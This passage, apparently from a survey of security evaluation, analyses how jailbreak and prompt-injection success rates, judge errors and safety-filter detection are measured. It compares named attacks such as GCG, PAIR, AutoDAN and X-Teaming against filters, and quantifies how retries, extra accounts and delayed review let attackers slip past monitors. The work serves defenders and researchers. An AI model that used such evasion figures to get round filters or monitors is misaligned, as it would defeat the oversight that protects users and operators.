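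Zero false alarms in a test don't rule out the problem unless the test was very large. Rassul and Rashid's detector raised none in 485 harmless runs, and they give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.79%. If the true rate were 0.79% and one run in a thousand were an attack, only about 11% of alerts would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. The 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and if the repeats added no new information, the interval would extend to 3.8%. The true rate may well be far lower, since no ordinary task has any use for the detector's fake tools, but the test can't confirm that.

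The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on the unit of measurement. An agent that reads 20 documents in a session gives a detector 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the FPR is 1% per document and the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 18% of harmless sessions. A defender who calculates precision from an FPR and a prevalence measured in different units will get a meaningless result.

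When a filter doesn't flag an email, the IT staff learn less than they might think. In the example, 99.99% of the unflagged emails are harmless, but 99.9% of all the firm's mail was harmless before filtering.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where the chance is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400. They also note that the judge's errors build up in the same way: if a judge misclassifies 1% of failures as successes, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

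Now suppose the operator closes the attacker's account at the first flag. Each attempt can end in three ways. With probability u it succeeds unflagged, and the attacker has won. With probability d the detector flags it, and the attacker is out. Otherwise the attempt fails quietly and the attacker starts again from the same position. The quiet failures only postpone the ending, so the outcome depends on the relative sizes of u and d:

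chance of an undetected success before the first flag = u / (u + d)

With u at 1% and d at 20%, this is 1/21, or about 5%, compared with 63% for 100 unmonitored attempts. A detector that misses four in five attempts can still be useful if someone acts on its flags.

The d in this formula covers all attempts, including failed ones, because a flag on a failed attack also removes the attacker. With Rassul and Rashid's 36% detection rate over all attempts and 2.3% rate of unflagged successes, an attacker has about a 6% chance of succeeding unnoticed before the first alarm.

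The formula counts a flagged success as a win for the defender, which is reasonable if the flag blocks the action. If the flag only produces an alert after the payroll file has gone, the chance that the file leaves at or before the first flag is a / (u + d). With an ASR of 5% and the same u and d, that chance is 24%.

### New accounts, false bans and attackers who learn

The 5% figure depends on the strong assumptions that attempts are independent with fixed values of u and d, that the operator enforces the ban immediately, and that the attacker has only one account. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected success with u held at 1%.

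| Detection rate per attempt | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

At a detection rate of 20%, an account lasts about five attempts on average before it is banned. An attacker with 21 accounts therefore gets about 100 attempts and has a 64% chance of success, practically the same as a single unmonitored attacker. Bans limit the number of attempts without making any single attempt harder, and they do so only as long as new accounts are hard to get.

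*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that treats a ban as a delay, which is closer to the truth than the permanent exit assumed in u / (u + d). The paper's hypothetical developer bans accounts and uses identity checks to make it harder to open new ones. During the main test, the developer doesn't actually ban the testers, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The size of the penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get round the identity checks.

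Banning people at the first flag also bans some ordinary users. With a false positive rate of 1% per request, a customer who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once and losing the account. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that suspends an account only after repeated suspicious requests, and bans it if the user continues making them.

A ban at the third flag would reduce that customer's risk from 63% to 8%, if false alarms are independent. It would also raise the attacker's chance of an undetected success from 5% to 14%, the same as giving the attacker three accounts. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. They would probably fall mostly on people whose normal work resembles an attack, such as security engineers who paste in malicious emails to analyse. These people could reach three flags quickly.

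Success rates also vary between requests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that averaging them over different requests and then applying the formula for K attempts gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never work. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 unwatched attempts. The actual chance for a randomly chosen request is 43%.

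Uneven detection is more dangerous for the defender. Suppose half the attackers happen to use wording that the filter never flags, and it flags the other half on 40% of attempts. The average detection rate is still 20%. With u at 1% for both groups and a limit of 100 attempts, the average chance of an undetected success is 33% instead of 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers the filter never flags.

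Attackers can also learn from failure. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an extreme case in which a defence stops the first attempt and the attacker then knows for certain how to beat it. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected, this attacker gets past a single defence undetected 64% of the time.

Lohn's main model has many attackers, each of whom must break several defences in turn and risks detection at every attempt. A defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, and an attacker who comes back after being caught counts as a new one. One example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts to break on average, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Lohn puts the chance of at least one undetected breach below 5%.

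That figure is much too low because the formula behind it uses the average number of attempts an attacker needs. Lucky attackers need far fewer and are the most likely to get through undetected. Under the same assumptions, an attacker has about a 51% chance of beating any one defence before being detected, and so about 4.5 chances in 100,000 of beating all 15. With 100,000 attackers, at least one undetected breach is about 99% likely. Lohn's broader conclusion, that small improvements in defence can offset large numbers of attackers, still holds. Doubling the detection rate to 10% lowers the chance of an undetected breach from about 99% to about 1%.

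The assumption of immediate enforcement fails whenever people review flags later. If the IT staff read the log once a day and the attacker can make 100 attempts before they do, the chance of an undetected success is back to 63%.

Indirect prompt injection fits the model worst. The stranger who emailed the office manager has no account with her firm to lose. The firm can block the sender's address, but the stranger can easily get a new one, and can send the same email to a hundred firms at once, before a flag at any of them takes effect.

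## Why success rates from different papers cannot be compared

The calculations so far have taken the attack success rate (ASR) as given. A defender often has to compare ASRs from two papers to decide which of two attacks is more dangerous or which of two models is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, even when the arithmetic is correct.

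### What an ASR estimates

They start with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of the patients who took a new drug survived for three years, compared with 40% of those who took the old one. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival in a wider population that includes future patients. If the trial had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the two figures would estimate different things, and comparing them would be worthless no matter how many patients took part.

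An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the chance that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues divide the threat model into three parts: a rule for what counts as success, the population of harmful requests that the test requests represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. If two papers differ in any of these, their ASRs estimate different quantities.

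A comparison of ASRs is meaningful if the quantities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each ASR measures its quantity accurately, which the paper calls measurement validity. Testing more requests reduces the random error in an ASR but doesn't help meet either condition.

A test can fail the second condition before any model has answered a request. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies in a large comparison of jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.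 Some of the responses counted as successes may have been ordinary answers to harmless requests.

### One response against 392

The main worked example concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One is Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies a model's text-generation settings. The 2023 paper that introduced it reported an ASR of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that the new method was more effective.

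The two attacks were allowed very different numbers of attempts per request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge to assess. For GCG, they sampled one response per request. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which the only response succeeded.

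An attack that works on only 1% of single responses would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, according to the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^K.

This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. For each request, GCG produces 500 candidate prompts on the way to its final one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of these candidates and count a success if any of them works. We can't tell from the published figures which attack would do better in that comparison.

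An ASR that allows hundreds of attempts per request also assumes that nobody is watching the attacker, or that nobody stops them. If a monitor on a hosted service had an independent 1% chance of flagging each attempt, it would have a 98% chance of flagging at least one of the 392.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

If extra attempts explain much of a jailbreak's success, repeating the harmful request should work too. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Chu and colleagues had allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but had sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.31.

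Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others had scored below 0.60. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable either, but a jailbreak that scores 0.60 with 50 attempts isn't clearly better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

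The 0.83 was measured at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's responses more random. In a related experiment on the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. In a hypothetical set of ten requests, if two always succeed and the other eight never do, the ASR is 20% after either one attempt or 49. If all ten succeed a fifth of the time, the ASR is still 20% after one attempt but nearly 100% after 49. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second case, as many requests became less likely to succeed and others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

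Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 plain requests, 100 times each. The classifier released with Generation Exploitation, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used as their judge, found at least one success for 80% of the requests. With a language model as judge, the figure was 50%, and with an informal reading of the responses it was about 42%. Repeating a request clearly helps the attacker, but the 0.83 probably includes many responses that a person would not count as harmful.

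### Attacks that overtake each other

Extra attempts can change which attack ranks higher, because they raise some attacks' ASR more than others'. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM has a higher ASR than one based on small random changes to the text when each gets one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, the random changes have the higher ASR.

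One explanation is that some requests are more likely to succeed than others, and that the distribution of these chances varies between attacks. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−a) when N is large. The value of a depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero, and a smaller a means that this share falls more slowly. If half the requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 20% will remain after 1,000.

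This makes it possible to compare two attacks at the same number of attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the calculation needs the number of successes for each request, so a reader who has only the overall ASR can't do it. The value of a also has to be estimated separately for every combination of attack, model and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't even define ASR clearly and omit its calculation from their published code.

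"Top-1" ASR, for example, has at least two meanings. Chu and colleagues count a request as broken if any version of the attack works on it. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer jailbreak instead measures each version's ASR over all requests and reports the highest. If two versions each break a different half of the requests, the first method gives an ASR of 100% and the second gives 50%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

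Even with equal attempts and the same definition of success, the judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the ASR that an imperfect judge will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true chance of success, and TPR and FPR describe the judge, not a detector. TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

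In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system nevertheless gets an expected ASR of 0.60 and the other 0.46. The formula gives the error rates behind these figures:

| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.46 |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.60 |

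Checking this judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem. To correct the attack success rates, a researcher would need the judge's true positive and false positive rates separately for every system and every attack, which few jailbreak papers report.

When real successes are rare, as they are on a well-defended model, most reported successes can be mistakes, just as most of a detector's alerts can be false when attacks are rare. If α is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, and roughly five in six reported successes are mistakes. Two well-defended models could therefore differ severalfold in ASR only because the judge mistakes one model's refusals for successes more often.

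Which of two models looks safer can depend on the judge used to score the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored its attack on two Anthropic models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often such judges are wrong by having people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five attack methods. The labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

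Those figures overstate the judges' general error rates. One judge had already flagged every response in the collection as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the collection lacked the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But an ASR counts the responses that a judge flags, so readers of ASRs need the error rate among flagged responses.

The same study found that false positives can make an attack rank higher. Best-of-N, which tries many variations of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the judge could wrongly mark any of them as a success. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were right. The correction is rough, since a request with twenty flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with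 one. The result still suggests that a single positive verdict is weak evidence of success when an attack makes thousands of attempts.

Judge errors don't always change how attacks rank. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) had judges assess each jailbreak ten times and counted only those judged harmful every time. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, but the attacks stayed in the same order. The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was switched off.

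The test used only ten requests per run, and a judge without randomness will repeat its mistakes. The result still fits the formula. Errors that affect every attack alike shift all the ASRs but keep their order, while errors that depend on the attack or the model can reverse it.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the judge matters. They tried eight published jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with the same 50 harmful requests for each model, or 150 cases per attack. They scored the responses with three judges. The first was keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, and the third was the language model Qwen3-30B, following written criteria. The table averages their results over the three models.

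| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The three attacks that rank highest under keyword matching rank eighth, sixth and fifth when the language model is the judge, while PAP rises from seventh to first. Readers also cannot correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one is always stricter than another. The classifier counts no successes for DeepInception, where the language model counts 56 in 150, but it counts far more successes than the language model for the attack in low-resource languages.

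For that attack, at least, the keyword-matching judge was fairly clearly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

They also changed the number of attempts. In the original test on Vicuna, with the language model as judge, DeepInception had one response per request and an ASR of 32%, while rewriting had up to 25 responses and an ASR of 64%. When both had at most five responses to choose from, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. A paper could therefore have reported either attack as much more successful, depending on which test it used. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not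 explain the whole reversal.

The study has several limits. All three models are small and two date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Nobody systematically labelled the responses, so it is unclear which judge was right overall. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for PAP, the attack it then ranked first as judge, and helped guide PAIR.

The judges also didn't all assess the same number of responses. When an attack produced several responses to a request, keyword matching counted a success if any of them passed, whereas the classifier assessed only one that a separate model had chosen. Part of the gap between those two columns is therefore another effect of the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring attacks could be luck, though luck can't explain a drop from 96.0% to 2.7%.

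### The best setting and all settings together

Most attacks have settings, such as which prompt template to use or how many examples to include. Papers often report the ASR for one combination of settings, usually the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compares this figure with union coverage, the share of requests that succeed under at least one of the tested combinations. It tests two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests.

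| Attack and model | Settings tested | Average ASR | Best single setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Union coverage exceeds the best single setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting's 17% leaves out more than half of the requests that the attack can break. The average across settings is far below the best setting. A paper could therefore report an ASR for bijection learning on Mistral-7B of 16% (average), 81% (best setting) or 100% (union) from the same responses and the same judge.

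Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests. That is plausible, but union coverage also gives the attacker more attempts, and the paper doesn't compare it with repeating the best setting the same number of times. On Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69% at their longest. If each template broke any given request with that probability, independently of the others, the three together would break about 93% of requests. They broke 88%, so extra attempts alone might explain the result.

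The average is even harder to interpret, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to test. Many of the 36 settings for bijection learning almost never worked, and leaving them out would have raised the average without changing the attack.

Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR measures the strongest single setting, but point out that an attacker can switch to another setting when that one fails. They are answering the objection that the best ASR is the right one to report because a real attacker would use the best setting. The figure a defender needs depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody intervenes. An attacker with one attempt can do no better than the best single setting, and may not know in advance which setting that is.

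### Attacks that never reached the model

A careful reader could find the choices in the examples so far in a paper's methods, but a fault in the test software is harder to see. Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection on which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an ASR of 62.8%. After Shaw corrected the benchmark and its software, the same model had an ASR of 0% across 43 attacks.

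One fault kept 39 of the 43 attacks from reaching the model. The software planted the malicious text only if a field describing the text's location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. The runs for those 39 attacks used whatever default material was in the shared test environment, but the benchmark still counted each run as an attack.

The other fault was the loose scoring rule described earlier, which counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success. Combined with the delivery fault, it meant an agent could count as compromised without ever seeing an attack.

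In the corrected test, the model opened the material containing the malicious text in 41 of the 43 runs and followed the instructions in none, so a failure to read the attacks doesn't explain the 0%. But the 0% doesn't show that the model is safe. The attacks were fixed in advance and fairly subtle, and Shaw warns that a cruder or better-adapted one might work. With only 43 attacks, the result is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

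The audit also doesn't show how much each fault contributed to the 62.8%. Shaw couldn't rescore attacks that the software had never delivered, and the corrected test used new environments for each task. Some of the original successes may have been real, since the default material already included a crude injection. The audit covers only one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

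An invalid ASR can look reasonable. The old software saved only percentages and kept no record of what the agent did in each run, so nobody could have found the faults from the results. One clue was that an undefended agent had a high false rejection rate, even though it had no defence that could reject requests.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading if most of them use the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two automated tools that search for prompt injections. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with new attacks. At worst, 47.5% of the attacks succeeded against the copy trained on PISmith's larger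 collection, compared with 27.5% against the other.

He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Both tools reward varied wording, which they can achieve by rephrasing a trick that already works.

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Each test used 40 tasks, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken. In one comparison, the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11. In the other three, the two defences differed by only one or two tasks.

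Near-duplicate attacks in a test set also distort the ASR. Suppose 90 of the 100 attacks are versions of one trick. A developer who blocks that trick can cut the ASR to 10%, even if every other attack still works.

### When one success is enough

Even when success rates can't be compared, a single successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. If a stranger's email can make the office manager's assistant send out the payroll file, the firm has a problem whether this happens in 80% of attempts or 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the use of attack tests to find such failures, and criticize only the comparison of rates.

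A single successful attack is enough evidence when the claim at issue is that something can't happen, or when one failure would be bad enough to act on. If a developer says that a filter blocks all requests of some kind, one request that gets through disproves the claim, whatever the attack success rate. One example can also show engineers what to fix, which a percentage can't.

However, the success has to be real. A person can check one response far more reliably than an automated judge can check thousands, and can use the record of an agent's run to confirm whether the file went to the attacker's address. Without such a check, a single reported success may just be the judge's mistake. A real attacker must also be able to do what the test allowed. For example, a success after 10,000 attempts proves little about a service that would have closed the account after 20.

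A single successful attack doesn't help a defender choose between two models or two filters, because attackers who try enough times will probably succeed at least once against either. Participants in the public competition described earlier did so against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. The choice depends on how often attacks succeed, how many attempts they take and how many of those attempts set off an alarm. The defender can compare those figures only if both products faced the same attacks under the same rules.

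## Experiments that run jailbreaks through safety filters

Most jailbreak papers test attacks on a model without filters, while companies usually put filters around theirs. Some studies run the same jailbreaks through several filters under the same rules, which avoids many of the problems of comparing separate papers. Few of these studies publish the undetected success rate.

### Ten jailbreaks and six filters

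Xin and colleagues tested ten published jailbreaks on seven models, five open ones and two from OpenAI, though they did not test every jailbreak on every model. They took 417 harmful requests from five existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a question about how bomb technology has evolved in the last few decades.

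They ran the jailbreak prompts and the models' replies through six filters and reported four rates, all as shares of the harmful requests:

- The original ASR is the share for which GPT-4, acting as the judge, finds the bare model's reply harmful.
- The input detection rate is the share for which the filter flags the prompt.
- The output detection rate is the share for which the filter flags the reply.
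- The pass rate is the share for which the filter flags neither.

Because the pass rate includes failed attacks, it can be far higher than the ASR. When the researchers used the AutoDAN jailbreak on Llama 2 7B, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 38% of the prompts and 11% of the replies, and the pass rate was 57%. The original ASR was 17%, so at least 40% of the attacks got past the filter but failed. For DeepInception on Qwen2.5-7B, the same filter's pass rate was 27% and the ASR was zero.

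The formula given earlier for two separate rates uses the pass rate and the ASR to calculate bounds on the undetected success rate. The table gives these bounds for AutoDAN on two models, along with each filter's FPR on the 417 harmless requests.

| Filter | FPR | Llama 2 7B (ASR 17%): pass rate | Undetected success | Mistral 7B (ASR 98%): pass rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
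| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 57% | 0–17% | 37% | 35–37% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 35% | 0–17% | 13% | 11–13% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 2% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3–5% |

Nearly every attack works on Mistral, so the pass rate is close to the undetected success rate. On Llama 2, OpenAI's filter might have caught every successful attack or none of them.

Xin and colleagues publish charts that show attack success and detection together, but only for Mistral. Four of the jailbreaks had an attack success rate of at least 94% on that model, so the charts add little information about them. They publish none for the Llama models, where the pass rate is most misleading.

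This gap affects one of their conclusions. Because pass rates were higher on the Llama models, Xin and colleagues infer that successful jailbreaks of those models tend to be stealthier. Failed attacks would produce the same pattern, because a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to flag. OpenAI's filter flagged 47% of Mistral's replies to AutoDAN but only 11% of Llama 2's, and Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks.

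A few of the printed figures can't be right. For example, PromptGuard is listed as flagging 99% of the prompts for the PAIR jailbreak on GPT-4o but letting 29% of cases past both checks.

### Caught by at least one filter

The study's main conclusion is that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak. Most of the evidence comes from PromptGuard and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers asked to classify the text.

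PromptGuard also flagged all 417 harmless requests, so its results don't show whether it can distinguish them from jailbreaks. The fault may lie in the set-up rather than the detector. Xin and colleagues added together PromptGuard's separate scores for jailbreaks and injections, and an ordinary user's instruction could easily score high as an injection. In the tests described earlier, Jacob and colleagues found that the same detector flagged only 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold.

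The results for o3 are better evidence. It let through no more than 9% of cases for any jailbreak on any model, so the conclusion holds for one usable filter, at least against jailbreaks that nobody had tuned to evade it. It had a false positive rate of 14% and cost about one cent per case. The table of costs lists its running time as about seven seconds per case. The text gives the same number in milliseconds, but seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.

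A defender who blocked every request flagged by any of the six filters would also block every harmless request in the test, because PromptGuard flags them all. Without PromptGuard, the combined FPR would be between 14% and 43%, depending on how much the other five filters' false positives overlap. If their errors were independent, it would be about 36%.

These rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, since few people ask about the history of bombs. But the harmless requests were plainly worded, with none of the role-play or code that jailbreaks use to disguise harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure how often a filter would flag a novelist's or programmer's harmless prompt that resembles a jailbreak.

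Detection rates measured on plainly worded harmful requests are also a poor guide to how well a filter detects jailbreaks. OpenAI's filter caught 77% of the harmful requests in their plain form, but 38% of the prompts in the AutoDAN example. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four filters on 1,879 unsafe prompts before and after applying ten jailbreaks to them, and also found that the jailbreaks made detection worse.

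### Filters compared on security, delay and false alarms

*SoK* comes closer to what a defender needs. It tests 13 filter set-ups against nine jailbreaks and reports the ASR of the whole system. The filter blocks whatever it flags, so this ASR is an undetected success rate. The table shows some of the averages for Llama 3 8B.

| Filter | What it checks | Pass rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
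| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Reply | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point. Llama 3 would presumably have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway. Measuring the detection rate without running the attacks on Llama 3 would have made the filter look much more useful than it was.

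GuardReasoner blocked 72% of the attacks when it checked prompts, but more than half of the original success rate remained, mostly because of X-Teaming, an attack that unfolds over several messages and adjusts to the replies. X-Teaming still succeeded 92% of the time and accounted for about three quarters of the 13.5% average undetected success rate. The average for the other eight jailbreaks was under 4%.

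The pass rates in the table aren't all comparable. For filters that check the prompt, *SoK* counts every attack the filter allows. For filters that check the reply, it counts only harmful replies that go undetected, which is why GuardReasoner's last two figures are the same. *SoK* describes the 14.1% as the best pass rate of all, but the counting is stricter for filters that check prompts.

*SoK* also measures false alarms, delay and memory use, then averages five normalised scores into a ranking. PromptGuard comes first, helped by its speed, small size and low false alarm rate. The prompt-checking version of GuardReasoner allowed the fewest successful attacks but comes last because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. The perplexity filter stopped almost nothing, yet it ranks ninth, above both versions of GuardReasoner. Equal weights suit hardly anyone, since a company worried about weapons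 instructions would accept a delay that a company running a shopping assistant could not. Both companies would do better to read the five scores separately.

False alarm rates also vary widely. One version of the SelfDefend filter flagged 22.1% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that act in a physical environment. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the filter never intervenes, and its hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs. The hazard success rate is usually lower, because an agent can accept an instruction and then fail to carry it out.

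### Limiting attacks to ordinary-looking text

The perplexity filter in *SoK* checks for unnatural text by measuring how hard each piece is to predict from what came before. Perplexity is high for the strings of gibberish that some automated jailbreaks add to a request. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to set a common rule for comparing attacks, under which a jailbreak counts only if its text is about as predictable as real text.

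Their measure uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, counted in a collection of a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token w after token v is the number of times the pair occurs, C(v, w), divided by the number of times v occurs:

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

They add one to the count of every pair, so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. For any eight tokens in a row, the perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over the seven pairs:

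perplexity = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

A prompt has to stay below 38,276 throughout, a limit Boreiko and colleagues chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. They call the 99.9% a true-positive rate because they treat natural text as the positive class. For a defender trying to detect attacks, it corresponds to a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

Researchers tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then with each attack adapted to stay within it.

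| Attack | Average ASR without the limit | Average ASR within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The right-hand column is an undetected success rate at a fixed false positive rate, like the measure Bryniarski and colleagues used for images. The ranking of the attacks depends on the adaptation. Unadapted PRS and GCG prompts contain such odd text that the filter stops nearly all of them, so a test with fixed prompts would have ranked these two attacks lowest. Once adapted, they beat the attacks designed to read naturally.

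The low ASRs are uncertain. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and found that their automated judge had counted 4% of the failures as successes. PAIR's ASR on several Llama models was between 2% and 5%, so its recorded successes on those models could all be such mistakes.

A stricter limit stops more attacks. In a smaller test with 50 requests, PRS's success rate on Llama 2 7B reached roughly 25% at most when the limit let 95% of ordinary text through, compared with about 62% at the usual limit. But the stricter limit also blocks one ordinary text in twenty, which would be unacceptable in most products.

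Even the 0.1% holds only for text like the mostly English collection used to set the limit. Boreiko and colleagues translated their harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to see how often the filter would reject them for their language alone. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They describe the rates for most of the simpler languages as low, though a company with German customers would probably find 29% too high.

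### Constitutional Classifiers

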